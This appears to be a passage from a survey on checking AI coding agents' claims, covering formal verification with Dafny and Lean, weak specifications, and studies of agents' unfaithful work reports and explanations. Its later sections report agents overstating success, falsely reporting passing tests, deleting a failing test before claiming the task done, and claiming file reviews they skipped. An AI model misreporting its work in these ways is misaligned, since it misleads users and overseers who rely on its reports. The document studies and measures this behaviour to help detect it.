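Each result needs its own rate, because a single average can hide the fact that a model reports changes everywhere. The reader's task determines how much it should count against the model when an explanation doesn't mention a change.

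The rates also need to be reported separately for programs of different sizes. A test of single functions would not have shown GPT-4's drop from 76.5% to 17.3%, and most results on newer models come from programs about as short as a single function. A realistic test for coding agents would include changes spread over many files and give the model access to the rest of the codebase.

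## Proving that code behaves as described

Someone who asks an agent to prove that its code works may want to see it work once, see it pass tests, or get a mathematical proof that covers every input. Programmers usually mean one of the first two. Willison (2025), in *Your job is to deliver code you have proven to work*, asks for both. The developer brings the program into a known state, uses the new feature and checks the result, then shows reviewers the commands and their output, or a video of the screen. The developer also adds an automated test that should fail if someone removes the change. Willison wants coding agents to prove their changes the same way.

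The rule about removing the change amounts to running the test on a mutant. For the 20-dollar cap in the library's `late_fee` function, a test with a book 12 days late meets the rule because it fails when the cap is removed, but a test with a book three days late passes with or without the cap. Even a good test checks the function only for the delays it includes.

### A proof about every late book

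A formal proof about a program starts from a precondition, which states the inputs that the claim covers, and a postcondition, which must hold when the function returns. For `late_fee`, the precondition is that the delay *d* is a whole number of at least 0. The postcondition is that the fee equals the smaller of 2*d* and 20. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, they look like this:

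```
method LateFee(days: int) returns (fee: int)
  requires days >= 0
  ensures fee == (if 2 * days < 20 then 2 * days else 20)
```

`requires` introduces the precondition and `ensures` the postcondition. The function has two branches, so the proof has two cases:

- If *d* ≤ 0, the function returns 0. The precondition rules out negative delays, so *d* is 0, and the smaller of 2 × 0 and 20 is 0.
- If *d* > 0, the function returns `min(2 * days, 20)`, which is exactly what the postcondition requires.

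Every delay falls under one of the two cases, so the claim holds for all of them, although there are infinitely many. The claim would be false without the precondition, because for a book returned three days early, the function returns 0, but the smaller of −6 and 20 is −6.

Loops take more work because they can run any number of times. The proof needs an invariant, a condition that is true before the first round and remains true after every round. Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *AxDafny*, give the example of a loop that adds up the numbers from 1 to *n*. Its invariant is that after *i* rounds the sum is *i*(*i* + 1)/2. This is true at the start, when both *i* and the sum are 0. The next round adds *i* + 1, and

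*i*(*i* + 1)/2 + (*i* + 1) = (*i* + 1)(*i* + 2)/2,

which is the same formula with *i* + 1 in place of *i*. After *n* rounds the sum is therefore *n*(*n* + 1)/2, whatever *n* is.

A proof checker accepts a formal proof only if every step follows. Dafny works out what must be proved and passes it to an automatic solver, which uses the invariants as hints. In Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs, a person or a model supplies the proof, and a small program called the kernel checks it. The reader has to trust the checker, but not whoever wrote the proof.

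### Valid proofs that say little

The claim "never more than 20" can also be proved. The first branch returns 0 and the second returns the smaller of 20 and another number, so the result can't exceed 20, even for negative delays. But the same claim could be proved of a function that charges nothing for any book, so proving it doesn't make it any more informative.

When nobody asks for more, models write a lot of code whose proofs establish very little. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) tested a published method in which a model writes a program in Dafny and a tool translates it into Python. They ran it with Claude Opus 4.7 on the 164 HumanEval problems, ten times each. Dafny accepted 99.1% of the programs, but 94.7% of the accepted ones had no postcondition, so Dafny had checked things such as whether they always finish, but not whether they return the right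 answer. Vempaty and colleagues blame the habit of reporting a single "verified" percentage rather than the method, whose example prompt contains no postcondition.

Requiring a postcondition solves only part of the problem. In the researchers' own system, every verified program has a postcondition that refers to a separate specification, but on two sets of Rust problems, 11.5% and 14.8% of the verified programs failed hidden tests. Weak specifications are one likely cause. In an example from the paper, a function should return the largest number in a list, but its specification only requires a result of at least 0, so a version that returns 0 for [5, 3, 7] passes verification.

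### Why no tool can check every claim

No tool can correctly determine, for every program and every claim about its behaviour, whether the claim is true. This follows from Rice's theorem. The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice showed in 1953 that if some programs have a certain behaviour and others don't, no algorithm can correctly sort all programs into the two groups.

No tool can always tell whether a function, such as one that calculates library fees, ever returns more than 20. Suppose a tool could. Take any program, and write a function that runs it and then returns 25. The function returns more than 20 exactly when the program finishes, so the tool could tell whether any program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this.

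The theorem is about all programs at once. It is still possible to prove a claim about a particular program, as with `late_fee`, or to build a tool that sometimes answers "don't know". A finished proof can also still be checked, because the checker only has to go through the steps. It therefore makes sense for whoever writes the code to supply the proof too.

The computer scientist George Necula developed this idea in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) so that a computer could safely run code from a stranger. The recipient publishes safety rules, such as which parts of memory a program may use. The stranger sends the code with a proof that it obeys these rules. The recipient's computer uses the code and the rules to work out the statement that needs proving, then checks the proof against it. If somebody tampers with the code on the way, either the check fails or the altered code is still safe.

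A coding agent can take the stranger's place. It may need many attempts to find a proof, but the recipient only has to check the one that works. Necula's recipient could write the safety rules once and apply them to every program. But an agent explaining code makes new claims about each function, and someone has to translate each claim into formal language.

### From English to a formal statement

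This translation is the central difficulty, because the checker checks the formal statement while the person reads the English. Suppose an agent writes "two dollars a day, at most 20" and proves only that `fee <= 20`. If the function charged three dollars a day with the same limit, the sentence would be false but the proof would still be valid. A reader who sees the sentence next to the word "verified" would have no reason to suspect the error.

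Xu and colleagues doubted that formal verification would suit non-experts, since it takes expertise to write the specifications. Models can now write them, so the problem becomes how to tell whether they are right. Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Transform Natural Language Intent into Formal Method Postconditions?*, had models turn English descriptions of 164 Python functions into postconditions. They counted a postcondition as correct if a reference solution satisfied it in every test. The postcondition `true` always passes, so they also measured how many faulty versions of the function each correct postcondition rejected. GPT-4 wrote ten postconditions per problem from the English alone, with these results:

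| What the prompt asked for | Correct postconditions | Problems with at least one correct | Faulty versions that a correct one rejected, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| The function's behaviour | 63% | 88% | 85% |
| Only one aspect of it | 77% | 96% | 52% |

When GPT-4 had to describe only one aspect, it made fewer mistakes, but its postconditions also caught fewer faults. The most common kind of check tested only the type of the result, such as whether it was a whole number, and rejected 27% of the faulty versions on average.

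Endres and colleagues then tried postconditions on 525 real bugs from Java projects and caught 64, or about 12%. They used models from 2023, so the results are little guide to what current ones can do. A postcondition that catches a bug is useful even if nobody reads it. Relying on it as a translation of the English description is riskier, because someone has to judge whether it is right. In a later study by Kaufman and Murali that drew on the same collection of postconditions, programmers judged the incorrect ones accurately only 49% of the time.

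*Clover* (2023) tries to replace the human judge by comparing the code, its English description and its formal annotations. GPT-4 has to rebuild one of them from another. It writes new code from the annotations alone, with the function's name disguised, and new annotations from the description alone. As in a round-trip test, a mismatch between the rebuilt version and the original suggests that something is wrong or missing, so the comparison should expose an incomplete claim such as `fee <= 20`.

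However, *Clover* uses GPT-4 to judge whether two English descriptions specify the same behaviour. Like other round-trip tests, it can also miss a gap in the English if the model always fills that gap in the same way.

### Asking the user about examples

In *Intent Formalization*, Lahiri (2026) argues that only the user can say whether a specification is right. Lahiri, a Microsoft researcher who also worked on the study by Endres and colleagues, describes a Dafny specification GPT-4 wrote for a function that finds the common elements of two lists. It required that every element of the result occur in both lists and that none appear twice. Expert reviewers had labelled the specification "strong", but an empty list always satisfies it. An automated check that tests whether a specification rejects wrong outputs exposed the flaw.

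Such checks need examples of right answers. TiCoder, a system by Lahiri and others, gets them by asking the user. It generates several candidate programs, looks for inputs on which they disagree, and asks whether a particular result is right. For example, it might ask whether the shared elements of [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should be [2, 2]. If the user says no, TiCoder drops the candidates that keep duplicates. In a study with 15 professional developers, the share of AI-written code that they judged correctly rose from 40% to 84% with TiCoder.

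The study had few participants and used benchmark problems, but the approach suits people who can't read formal language. The shop owner could easily answer "Should a €60 order with a €20 voucher ship free?", but would be asked only if the candidate programs treated vouchers differently. Lahiri also warns that generating enough candidates takes a lot of computation for large pieces of code.

Translation errors are easier to limit when the formal language covers a single subject. In 3DGen, another system Lahiri describes, agents translate the prose of internet standards into a small language for data formats. A tool then generates code that is guaranteed to match the formal description. 3DGen has produced code for reading 20 standard formats. The guarantee doesn't cover the translation, so if an agent misreads the standard, the code will correctly implement the wrong format. But a description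 of a data format leaves much less room for misreading than a request to change a shop.

### What agents could prove in 2026

Proving a formal statement has become much easier and cheaper, but GPT-5.5 still failed at most proofs in a May 2026 benchmark. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,006 programming-competition problems for Verus, a verifier for Rust. With one attempt at each task, GPT-5.5 wrote correct code for 97.5% of the problems and an adequate specification for 57.2%. When given both the specification and the code, it found a proof for only 13.8%. When given the English description, it produced all three for 6.8%.

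By October, Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues had proofs for all 1,007 problems then in the VeriContest benchmark (*Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier*, 2026). They translated the Rust programs and their specifications into Lean, and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote the proofs. The median proof took 3.4 minutes and cost $1.20.

The following month, *AutoSpec* (Li and Wang, 2026) tested eight agents on 159 other Rust programs, also with Lean. The best agent, running Opus 5.5, proved 89% of the smaller programs correct but only half of the larger ones. Many of the larger programs are harder than most competition problems because their specifications involve theorems from the research literature.

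| Source | Verifier or proof language | What the system received | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | Verus | specification and code, one attempt | 13.8% |
| Breen and colleagues, existing programs | Dafny | specification and code, up to 20 attempts | 92.7% |
| Breen and colleagues, competition problems | Dafny | specification but no code, up to 20 attempts | 56.4% |
| Serbanuta and colleagues | Lean | specification and code, up to 40 official checks per theorem | 100% |
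| Li and Wang | Lean | specification and code, up to 100 tool calls | 73.0% |

The rise from 13.8% to 100% on VeriContest overstates how much the models improved in five months, because the October agents used Lean instead of Verus and could correct their mistakes. Feedback makes a large difference. *Eureka* (2026) reports that on the Lean benchmark VERINA, agents that revise their proofs using Lean's error messages all prove at least 84.7% of the tasks, while general-purpose models prove between 10.6% and 19.6%. The models have also improved a great deal. Li and Wang gave the older Claude Opus 4.5 the same tools and number of steps as Opus 5.5, and it proved 3.8% of the programs, compared with 73.0% for Opus 5.5.

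Breen and colleagues compare the Dafny result of 92.7% with 86.2% for the strongest earlier system they found. However, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports that a single model had already reached about 89%, so the advance is smaller than it seems.

In every row of the table, the system received a ready-made specification. Serbanuta and colleagues did not repeat the task of writing specifications from English, at which GPT-5.5 had succeeded 57.2% of the time. Even specifications that people have reviewed can have gaps. Xie and colleagues ran postconditions from their benchmark on deliberately wrong outputs, and 60 accepted some of them. One of these, for a function that finds the first and last position of a number in a sorted list, accepted the positions −9 and −8.

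An existing program can serve as the specification, which avoids English altogether. In *Agentic Verified Optimization of Real-World Software* (2026), the task is to write a faster version of a function and prove that both versions return the same result for every valid input. Agents often claim to have reorganised code without changing what it does, and this kind of proof can check that claim. If the old version returns a wrong result for a valid input, the proof guarantees that the new version does too.

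### A compiler with 1,091 empty theorems

Agents have also produced proofs for software far larger than a competition problem. CompCert is a compiler for the programming language C, with a formal proof that the compiled program behaves as the C code requires. The first verified version took about three person-years. In *CompCert4Lean*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) moved the core of the current version to Lean from Rocq, another proof language. The original has about 149,000 lines of Rocq. One expert directed agents working in parallel, and they finished in about six weeks, with all 4,908 required proofs in place. The resulting compiler produces working Linux programs.

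The agents first translated the definitions and theorem statements, and left most of the proofs for later. The translation compiled without revealing a serious problem. Other agents then compared it with the original and found that 1,091 theorem statements had turned into `True`. Lean would have accepted a proof of each one. The team repaired the statements before starting most of the proofs, and went through 11 broad rounds of review.

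These reviewers could compare the two versions line by line because the original theorems were already in formal language. That isn't possible when the original is an instruction in ordinary English, such as "make orders over €50 ship free".

The finished theorem also covers only part of the translation from C code to a program the computer can run. It starts after another program has worked out the structure of the C code, and it ends at assembly code, a readable form of machine instructions. It doesn't cover the tools that turn assembly code into the final program. It also assumes that its definitions describe the C language and the processor correctly. A good explanation would tell the user where the proof starts and ends, since a bug in an unproved part can still produce a faulty program.

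### What is hard to put in a postcondition

Most postconditions specify what a program returns, not how long it takes. Breen and colleagues' system proved that its solutions to 75 easy competition problems met their specifications. When the researchers converted these solutions to Python and ran the competition's tests, 32 passed, 39 ran out of time and 4 ran out of memory. None gave a wrong answer. The conversion to Python caused part of the delay, but the specifications also put no limit on running time, so a slow method that was easy to prove correct counted as a success. A specification can include a limit, such as a maximum number of steps, but how many seconds those steps take depends on the computer.

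A subtler problem is that computers usually store decimal numbers with small rounding errors. In Python, three deliveries at €4.90 come to 14.700000000000001 euros. Li and Wang replace these stored numbers with exact ones so that agents can use ordinary mathematics. Their proofs therefore show that the method is right, but not that the real program gives the exact result. The difference may not matter for a sorting program, but it could matter for one that checks whether a payment equals an invoice.

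Outside services are harder to prove things about because their code isn't available to the person writing the proof. The shop can prove that it marks an order as paid only after the payment company confirms the payment. To prove that the money has arrived, it would have to assume that the company's confirmations are always true. Such assumptions are legitimate, but the explanation has to mention them because the proof doesn't cover cases where they fail. Lahiri also asks what a postcondition would mean for code that waits for events and responds to them.

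No formula can express whether customers find the checkout page easy to use. An agent could prove that they can reach it within three clicks and that every button has a label, but the page might still confuse them. The shop owner would get better evidence by watching a few people try to buy something.

### Grading explanations against computed answers

Exact methods can also test how well a model explains things. In *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking*, Gross and Spieker (2026) tested explanations of decision policies, which are rules for choosing an action in each situation. A policy might steer a robot across slippery ice, and a language model might then explain why the robot turned left. To judge the explanation, a tester has to know whether turning left was a good idea.

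A model checker is a program that can work this out by going through every situation that can arise and computing, for example, the highest possible chance of reaching the goal from each one. Gross and Spieker used one on seven small problems, including a river-crossing puzzle and a scheduling task. They asked three language models questions such as which action is best, or whether the goal is still within reach, and compared their answers with the model checker's. Qwen3.5 was right 85% of the time and Gemma 4 31B 70%. Random guessing scored 51%, and the tiny Gemma 3 1B only 43%, on questions chosen to be difficult.

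The method carries over best to parts of a program that move between a few states. An order in the shop might be unpaid, paid, shipped or refunded. A model checker could work out whether an order can ever ship before the customer has paid, and a script could compare the result with the agent's explanation. The whole shop would have far too many possible states to check this way, so somebody would first have to simplify the program into a smaller model. A mistake in the simplification would make the computed answers wrong.

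The models also answered fixed questions, and nobody graded free-text explanations. The questions were about the best possible action, not what a particular policy does, whereas an explanation of code has to describe the program as it is. Gross and Spieker regard correct answers as necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation.

They also suggest that the scores indicate how far to trust the same models where no exact answers exist. Their own results make this doubtful. Qwen3.5 scored 99% on the river-crossing puzzle but only 59% on the scheduling task. The puzzle is famous, so the solution may have been in its training data. Since the scores differ this much between two small problems, a good score on either is weak evidence of how well a model would explain an unfamiliar codebase.

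## What agents say about their own work and reasons

An agent's closing message usually contains claims that nobody can check by running the finished program. "I ran all the tests" is a claim about what the agent did, which a reader can check against the record of its work. "I used a queue because orders arrive in bursts" is partly a claim about why the agent made a choice, and no log can show whether that was its actual reason.

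### Claims that users disputed

Yang and colleagues studied work reports in SWE-chat, a public collection of sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects and agreed to share the logs. To find reports that certainly had something wrong with them, they looked for conversations in which a user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted or corrected the mistake. They started from 1,221 passages that other researchers had already labelled as inaccurate self-reports, and found 395 claims that met this condition. For 56 of them, the records were too thin to show what had gone wrong. Two of the researchers compared the other 339 with the user's request and the work record, and sorted them into four categories:

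| Category | Claims | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 235 | 69.3% | The agent added a drop-down list to one form and reported that all changes were in place, but other controls on the page still used text boxes. |
| Misreported observations | 45 | 13.3% | The agent reported that a to-do list had grown from 6 items to 14. It had grown to 10. |
| Faulty technical explanations | 42 | 12.4% | The agent claimed that a tool never prints its closing message in a trial run. The user had the output of a trial run with that message in it. |
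| Misattributed evidence | 28 | 8.3% | The agent reported that a fix was already in a pull request, which had merged over an hour before the fix existed. |

Some claims belong to two categories, so the shares add up to slightly more than 100%.

In the largest category, the agent had most often left part of the job undone. In other cases, the code failed under a condition the agent had promised it would handle, or the agent treated a limited check as proof that everything worked. One agent tested a plugin with a stand-in for the software the plugin was supposed to work with. The plugin started in 19 milliseconds, and the agent told the user that it should start normally, but it hung the next time the user tried it.

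These shares probably depend on how the researchers found the claims. The 69.3% is a share of the mistakes that somebody caught and the agent conceded. Users notice when a feature still doesn't work, but they may never find out that the agent's explanation of the cause was wrong, so faulty explanations may be more common than 12.4% suggests.

### Passing tests and a false "Done"

In one session, an agent had to bring an outside contributor's pull request up to date. It merged the changes, ran 225 tests, which all passed, pushed the result to a new branch, and reported "Done". The user saw that the pull request still had conflicts and asked about it. The agent had pushed to the project's main repository, but the pull request followed a branch in the contributor's own copy. The agent first tried a different branch name, which changed nothing, then found the contributor's copy and pushed the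 work there. This time it also checked that the pull request pointed to the new version.

In another session, a program kept failing because its database tables didn't exist. The agent added calls at the start to a routine that was supposed to create the tables, and assured the user that they would exist before anything tried to read them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. When challenged, the agent reread the routine and found that it threw away every SQL database command because each one began with a comment.

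Both agents did real work, and most of what they reported about it was true, but their claims about the result were false. Someone who only checked the record for evidence of the 225 tests would have found it and been satisfied, although those tests had nothing to do with where the code ended up. It is better to start from the claim and work out what the record would have to contain if it were true. For "Done", the record would have to show the agent checking the pull request after the push, and for the database fix, a query that finds the tables after a restart. Both checks take little effort, but neither agent had made its check when it reported.

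Dealing with a disputed claim took an average of 4.3 further user messages and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were three messages and 5.57 minutes, so a few long cases pull up the averages. The recorded time is a poor measure of how much time the false claim itself added, because it excludes the user's reading and thinking between messages and includes work the agent would have had to do anyway, such as pushing to the right place. Users sounded dissatisfied in 40% of their messages in these exchanges, compared with 18% in a sample from other sessions, though the broken software could explain part of the difference.

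A false report may do more harm if nobody notices it. Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten agents chains of 20 requests, each building on the one before. The agents completed 95% of the requests when they got them separately, but only 51% in chains. They declared a request done once their own tests passed. If those tests had missed a mistake, the next request failed about twice as often. The completion rate rose to 59% when an outside check flagged incorrect work and the agent got one chance to repair it.

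### How common unfaithful reports are

To estimate how often this happens, Yang and colleagues drew 500 sessions at random and took at most one work report from each, which gave them 435 reports. Of these, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim, and 100 of those contained two or more. A claim that merely goes beyond the record also counts as unfaithful, and a long report has more chances to include one, so the figure doesn't mean that 37% of the reports were wrong about the main result.

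Counting only severe cases gives a much lower figure. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 sessions, some from SWE-chat and some from the research organisation Transluce, and found that agents badly misrepresented their success in about 2%. One agent, asked to convert a set of tests to a new format, deleted a test that kept failing, noted this in its reasoning, and then reported with a green tick that the tests had been converted. Somebody deciding how much to trust agents needs both figures, since 2% is how often a report might make them change tools and 37% is closer to how often a report needs correcting.

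Yang and colleagues started from labelled passages in a larger study, *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). That study used a model to search 20,574 sessions for episodes in which a developer corrected an agent or objected to what it had done. Inaccurate self-reports featured in 22.58% of the 16,118 episodes. Only breaking an explicit instruction (38.33%) and misunderstanding what the developer wanted (26.95%) were more common. These are shares of the complaints, so they can't show how many reports were inaccurate, and the data leave out inaccurate reports that nobody questioned.

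From February 2025 to April 2026, developers had to correct agents less and less often per message, but inaccurate self-reports made up a growing share of the corrections. That growing share is thin evidence for Yang and colleagues' view that the problem is growing. A share can grow just because other problems shrink faster, and the share of faulty code did fall. The later months also contained more sessions with command-line agents, where self-reports accounted for more of the trouble (26.66%) than they did with agents inside a code editor (20.36%). When Tang and colleagues separated the two settings, the share still rose in both, but neither rise was statistically significant.

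Unlike these studies, *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) controlled what the agents had to do. It asked them to review sets of files, for example in a security audit of a billing service, and counted a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file. Twelve models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, still left at least one file unopened in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of these incomplete reviews, the agent either claimed to have read everything or didn't mention the gap. That rate ranged from 59% for Opus 5 to 96% for the GPT-5.6 version called Luna.

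The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted their review was incomplete missed even more, 77%, but their users knew that someone still had to check the files. The tasks were deliberately demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour, so these rates are too high to apply to everyday work.

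### What a report leaves out

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared agents' final reports in SWE-chat with the session logs. The median session contained 59 actions and the median report made four claims. On average, a report mentioned about one action in eleven. This isn't a fault in itself, since a short report has to omit most of what happened.

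Their second finding is more worrying. Many agents state a plan before they start, and the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan rather than what it had done. The measure is crude because it compares only the order of broad types of action, such as reading and writing, and a report with four claims gives it little to compare. But the finding suggests that the parts of the record most worth reading are those where the agent departed from its plan.

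They also describe an agent that reported "All tests pass" after a session in which it had searched the test files for text but had never run a test.

### Checking a report automatically

Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector to do this checking. It uses GPT-6 Astra with instructions based on the four categories. The model gets the complete report and the record only up to that point. It picks out the checkable claims, looks for evidence on each, and returns a verdict with its reasons and excerpts from the record. For comparison, the researchers gave the same model the same material and asked only whether the report contained any unfaithful claims.

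They scored both methods on 2,356 claims from 409 of the randomly chosen reports. The counts in this table follow from the percentages that they published:

| | FaithDetector | Plain request |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims flagged, out of 484 | 421 (86.98%) | 289 (59.71%) |
| Faithful claims flagged by mistake, out of 1,872 | 42 | 78 |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

Macro-F1 averages two F1 scores, one for recognising unfaithful claims and one for recognising faithful ones. Most claims are faithful and easy to recognise, which raises the average for both methods. The first row matters more to a reviewer, and it shows that the plain request missed two in five unfaithful claims while FaithDetector missed about one in eight.

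One claim that only FaithDetector caught was that a list had "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the user moves down the page. The agent's code loaded them only when the user pressed a button. One of FaithDetector's false alarms involved npm, a tool that installs software packages. The agent had reported that the installation created a certain file. The record showed that the file hadn't existed before and that the installation had succeeded. npm normally creates this file, so the researchers accepted the claim, but FaithDetector flagged it because nobody had checked that the file was there. A cautious reviewer might agree with the detector, but if agents had to confirm every routine side effect, their reports would be longer and harder to read.

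The study's sessions come from public projects whose developers chose to share them, so the results may not hold inside companies. The researchers warn that their labels may contain the same errors as the detector's verdicts, which would inflate its score. The score also leaves out claims that couldn't be confirmed or refuted from the records. The plain request was a single sentence, so the comparison can't show whether the four categories helped or whether any detailed instructions would have done as well.

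Other attempts to have models check such claims have gone badly. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, older model, to decide whether the log supported claims that simple matching rules couldn't classify. In a sample of 99, the model accepted 67%, but a person who read the same logs accepted only 36%. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) suggests that models may be this lenient because they tend to take an agent's confident closing message as evidence that the task is complete. GPT-6 Astra is a much stronger model, and FaithDetector has to quote its evidence, which makes it harder to accept a claim on tone alone. The quotation also lets a person check a flag without reading the whole record.

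### Reasons that no log contains

Suppose the agent working on the shop writes, "I used a queue because orders can arrive faster than the payment company accepts them." A queue is a list in which orders wait until the program gets to them. The agent is making three claims. The first is that orders can arrive that fast, which can be checked against the shop's sales data. The second is that the queue can handle such a rush, which can be checked by testing the program. The third is that the agent chose a queue because of these rushes.

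The work record can make the third claim more or less believable. If the agent opened the sales data just before it wrote the queue, the reason is plausible. If it never looked at any information about orders, the agent may have made the reason up afterward. But an agent could read the sales data and still choose a queue because the shop's email code has one. Its chain of thought may not show this, because a model can leave out something that influenced it.

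In 2023, Turpin and colleagues found that models often followed a hint or a stereotype that their explanations never mentioned, and Lanham and colleagues tested whether models' answers depended on their written reasoning at all, as *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. Turpin's test stopped being useful when newer models learned to ignore the hints, because a model that ignores a planted hint passes whatever its real reasons are. According to Mayne, Kang and colleagues, Anthropic retired the test with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

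### Testing a reason by what it predicts

In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne and colleagues built a test on the idea that a faithful explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. Suppose a model diagnoses heart disease and gives the patient's age as the deciding factor. An observer would expect a different answer for a much younger patient with the same symptoms. If the model's answer stays the same, the explanation has misled the observer.

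The researchers turned seven public datasets into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon leave. For each question they found a similar one in the same dataset that differed in at most two facts, which gave 7,000 pairs. They put the questions to 18 models and asked for explanations. Five models, some of them also among the 18, played the observer. Each had to predict the answer to the second question of a pair, first knowing only the answer to the first and then with the explanation as well. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation brought:

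score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the observers are right 70% of the time without explanations and 80% with them, the explanations have removed 10 of the 30 percentage points of error, so the score is 33%. A score of 0 means the explanations didn't help, and a negative score means they made the observers less accurate.

All 18 models had positive scores, from 11% to 37%. Larger models did better than very small ones, but beyond a modest size there was no clear trend. Scores also varied by subject, averaging 43% for questions about diabetes and 6% for moral dilemmas.

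An explanation could also help because it contains useful information about the subject, whoever wrote it. To test this, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer, such as Claude 4.5 instead of GPT-5. Scores fell by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, depending on the model family. A model's explanations therefore seem to contain some information about its own decisions that an outsider can't work out. But the drop is small compared with scores of around 30%, so most of the benefit came from information that another capable model could have supplied.

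Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, which the researchers define as all five observers making the wrong prediction. The smallest model had the highest rate, and the leading models' rates were mostly between 6% and 9%. In one dilemma, a car could drive on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to drive on, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it followed the principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve and kill the men.

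Some predictions are wrong by chance, because a model may answer the same question differently when asked again. An observer who knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would still have scored only 78%. The model's explanations scored 36%, so randomness accounts for less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that existing tests of faithfulness don't suit models' explanations of themselves. Its objections include the randomness of models' answers and the fact that asking for an explanation can change how well a model performs. Randomness is less of a problem for the prediction test than for a test based on single answers, because a tester can repeat the questions and measure how much the answers vary. The second objection is harder to answer, because an agent that knows it will have to justify a design might choose a different one.

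### The same test for a design choice

The study's percentages don't apply to coding agents. The models it tested are about a year old, and they answered yes or no to a short description. A coding agent makes hundreds of connected choices, each of which may depend on a file it happened to open, and the researchers say nobody has worked out how to extend the test to free text. The idea behind the test does apply well to coding agents, as does the comparison with explanations by other models.

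A tester could avoid the free-text problem by asking about one decision at a time. Say the agent used a queue, and gave as its reason that orders arrive in bursts. In the original task they do arrive in bursts, but the shop's email code also uses a queue already. The tester writes three variants of the task that change one or both of these facts. The agent then works on each variant 20 times, since a single run could go either way by chance. Every run needs a fresh session, because an agent that can see its earlier explanation may try to stay consistent with it. Here are some invented results:

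| Orders | Existing email code | What the stated reason predicts | Runs in which the agent used a queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| steady | uses a queue | no queue | 18 of 20 |
| in bursts | uses no queue | queue | 3 of 20 |
| steady | uses no queue | no queue | 1 of 20 |

An observer who knows only that the agent used a queue in the original task might predict a queue every time, and would be right in 22 of the 60 runs. Given the agent's stated reason, the observer would be right in 24, for a score of 2/38, or about 5%. Given the explanation "the email code already uses a queue", the observer would be right in 54, for a score of 32/38, or about 84%. The agent was evidently copying the existing code, even if its remark about bursts was sensible.

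If the tester had only removed both facts at once, instead of changing each one separately, the agent would have stopped using queues and its stated reason would have looked correct.

Sixty agent runs for one design choice would cost far more than a team would routinely pay, so the method makes more sense for comparing models or finding out which kinds of reasons an agent tends to invent. Mayne and colleagues could also take their variants from real data, but real programming tasks rarely come in pairs that differ in only two facts, so somebody would have to write the variants and make sure they were coherent. If a variant paired a shop that gets five steady orders a day with code for processing thousands at once, the agent might react to the mismatch.

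Even a high score is evidence only of what the agent usually does. In any one session, an agent that nearly always follows the existing code could still have chosen a queue because of the sales data.

### Does a maintainer need the real reason?

Suppose a programmer takes over the shop a year later and wants to simplify the code by removing the queue. They need to know what would go wrong without it. If the agent explained that the queue protects the shop when orders arrive in bursts, the programmer can check recent sales for bursts and send a few hundred test orders to a copy of the shop without the queue. If orders do arrive in bursts and the copy fails, the queue should stay, whether or not the agent was thinking of bursts when it wrote the code.

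People's reasons aren't fully reliable either. *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation* (2026) mentions experiments in which people gave convincing reasons for choices that the experimenters had secretly switched. Some of the reasons programmers remember for their designs are presumably just as unreliable, but their colleagues still find them useful.

A good reason is usually enough for deciding whether to keep a piece of code, if it is true of the program and the shop. But it can mislead the programmer when the agent's real reason was different and still applies. Suppose the agent first sent orders directly to the payment company, saw the request time out, and switched to a queue, but then wrote that the queue was for bursts of orders because that sounded like a proper design argument. Everything it wrote about the shop and the program may have been true at the time. A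 year later, the programmer finds that orders now arrive steadily, removes the queue, and brings back the timeouts.

The agent's real reason for a design also matters to people who will give it more work. If it used a queue only because the email code had one, it will probably copy other patterns from the codebase, including bad ones. And if it chose a design to get past a failing test, the team would want to know, even if the design is good.

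A team can't be sure that an agent will give its real reason for a choice, but it can ask for an explanation that depends less on that reason. For example, the agent could write: "The queue holds orders until the payment company can take them. Sending them directly timed out when I tried it. I did not try any other design." The programmer can test the first sentence on the program and check the other two in the record of the agent's work.

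## How agents teach a codebase and what people learn

It takes a programmer a few seconds to read a short note about why the shop has a queue. Understanding a whole change takes longer, even if every sentence about it is true, so some developers have their agents prepare something closer to a lesson.

### Explainers, simulations and animations

Litt made a command called `/explain-diff`, which he uses every day to have an agent turn a finished change into a document. In one example, the change made the garden in a video game look three-dimensional. The document starts with how the game engine worked before the change, then states the goal and explains isometric projection, a way of drawing solid objects on a flat screen. In an interactive picture, the reader can drag rocks around the garden and watch their coordinates change. The code comes last, in what Litt calls a "literate diff", which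 presents the changed lines in a sensible order with prose between them.

An explainer for the shop's free delivery rule could start with the prices before and after vouchers. Only `order.subtotal` appears in the diff, and a reader new to the shop's code can't tell from that name that there is another price.

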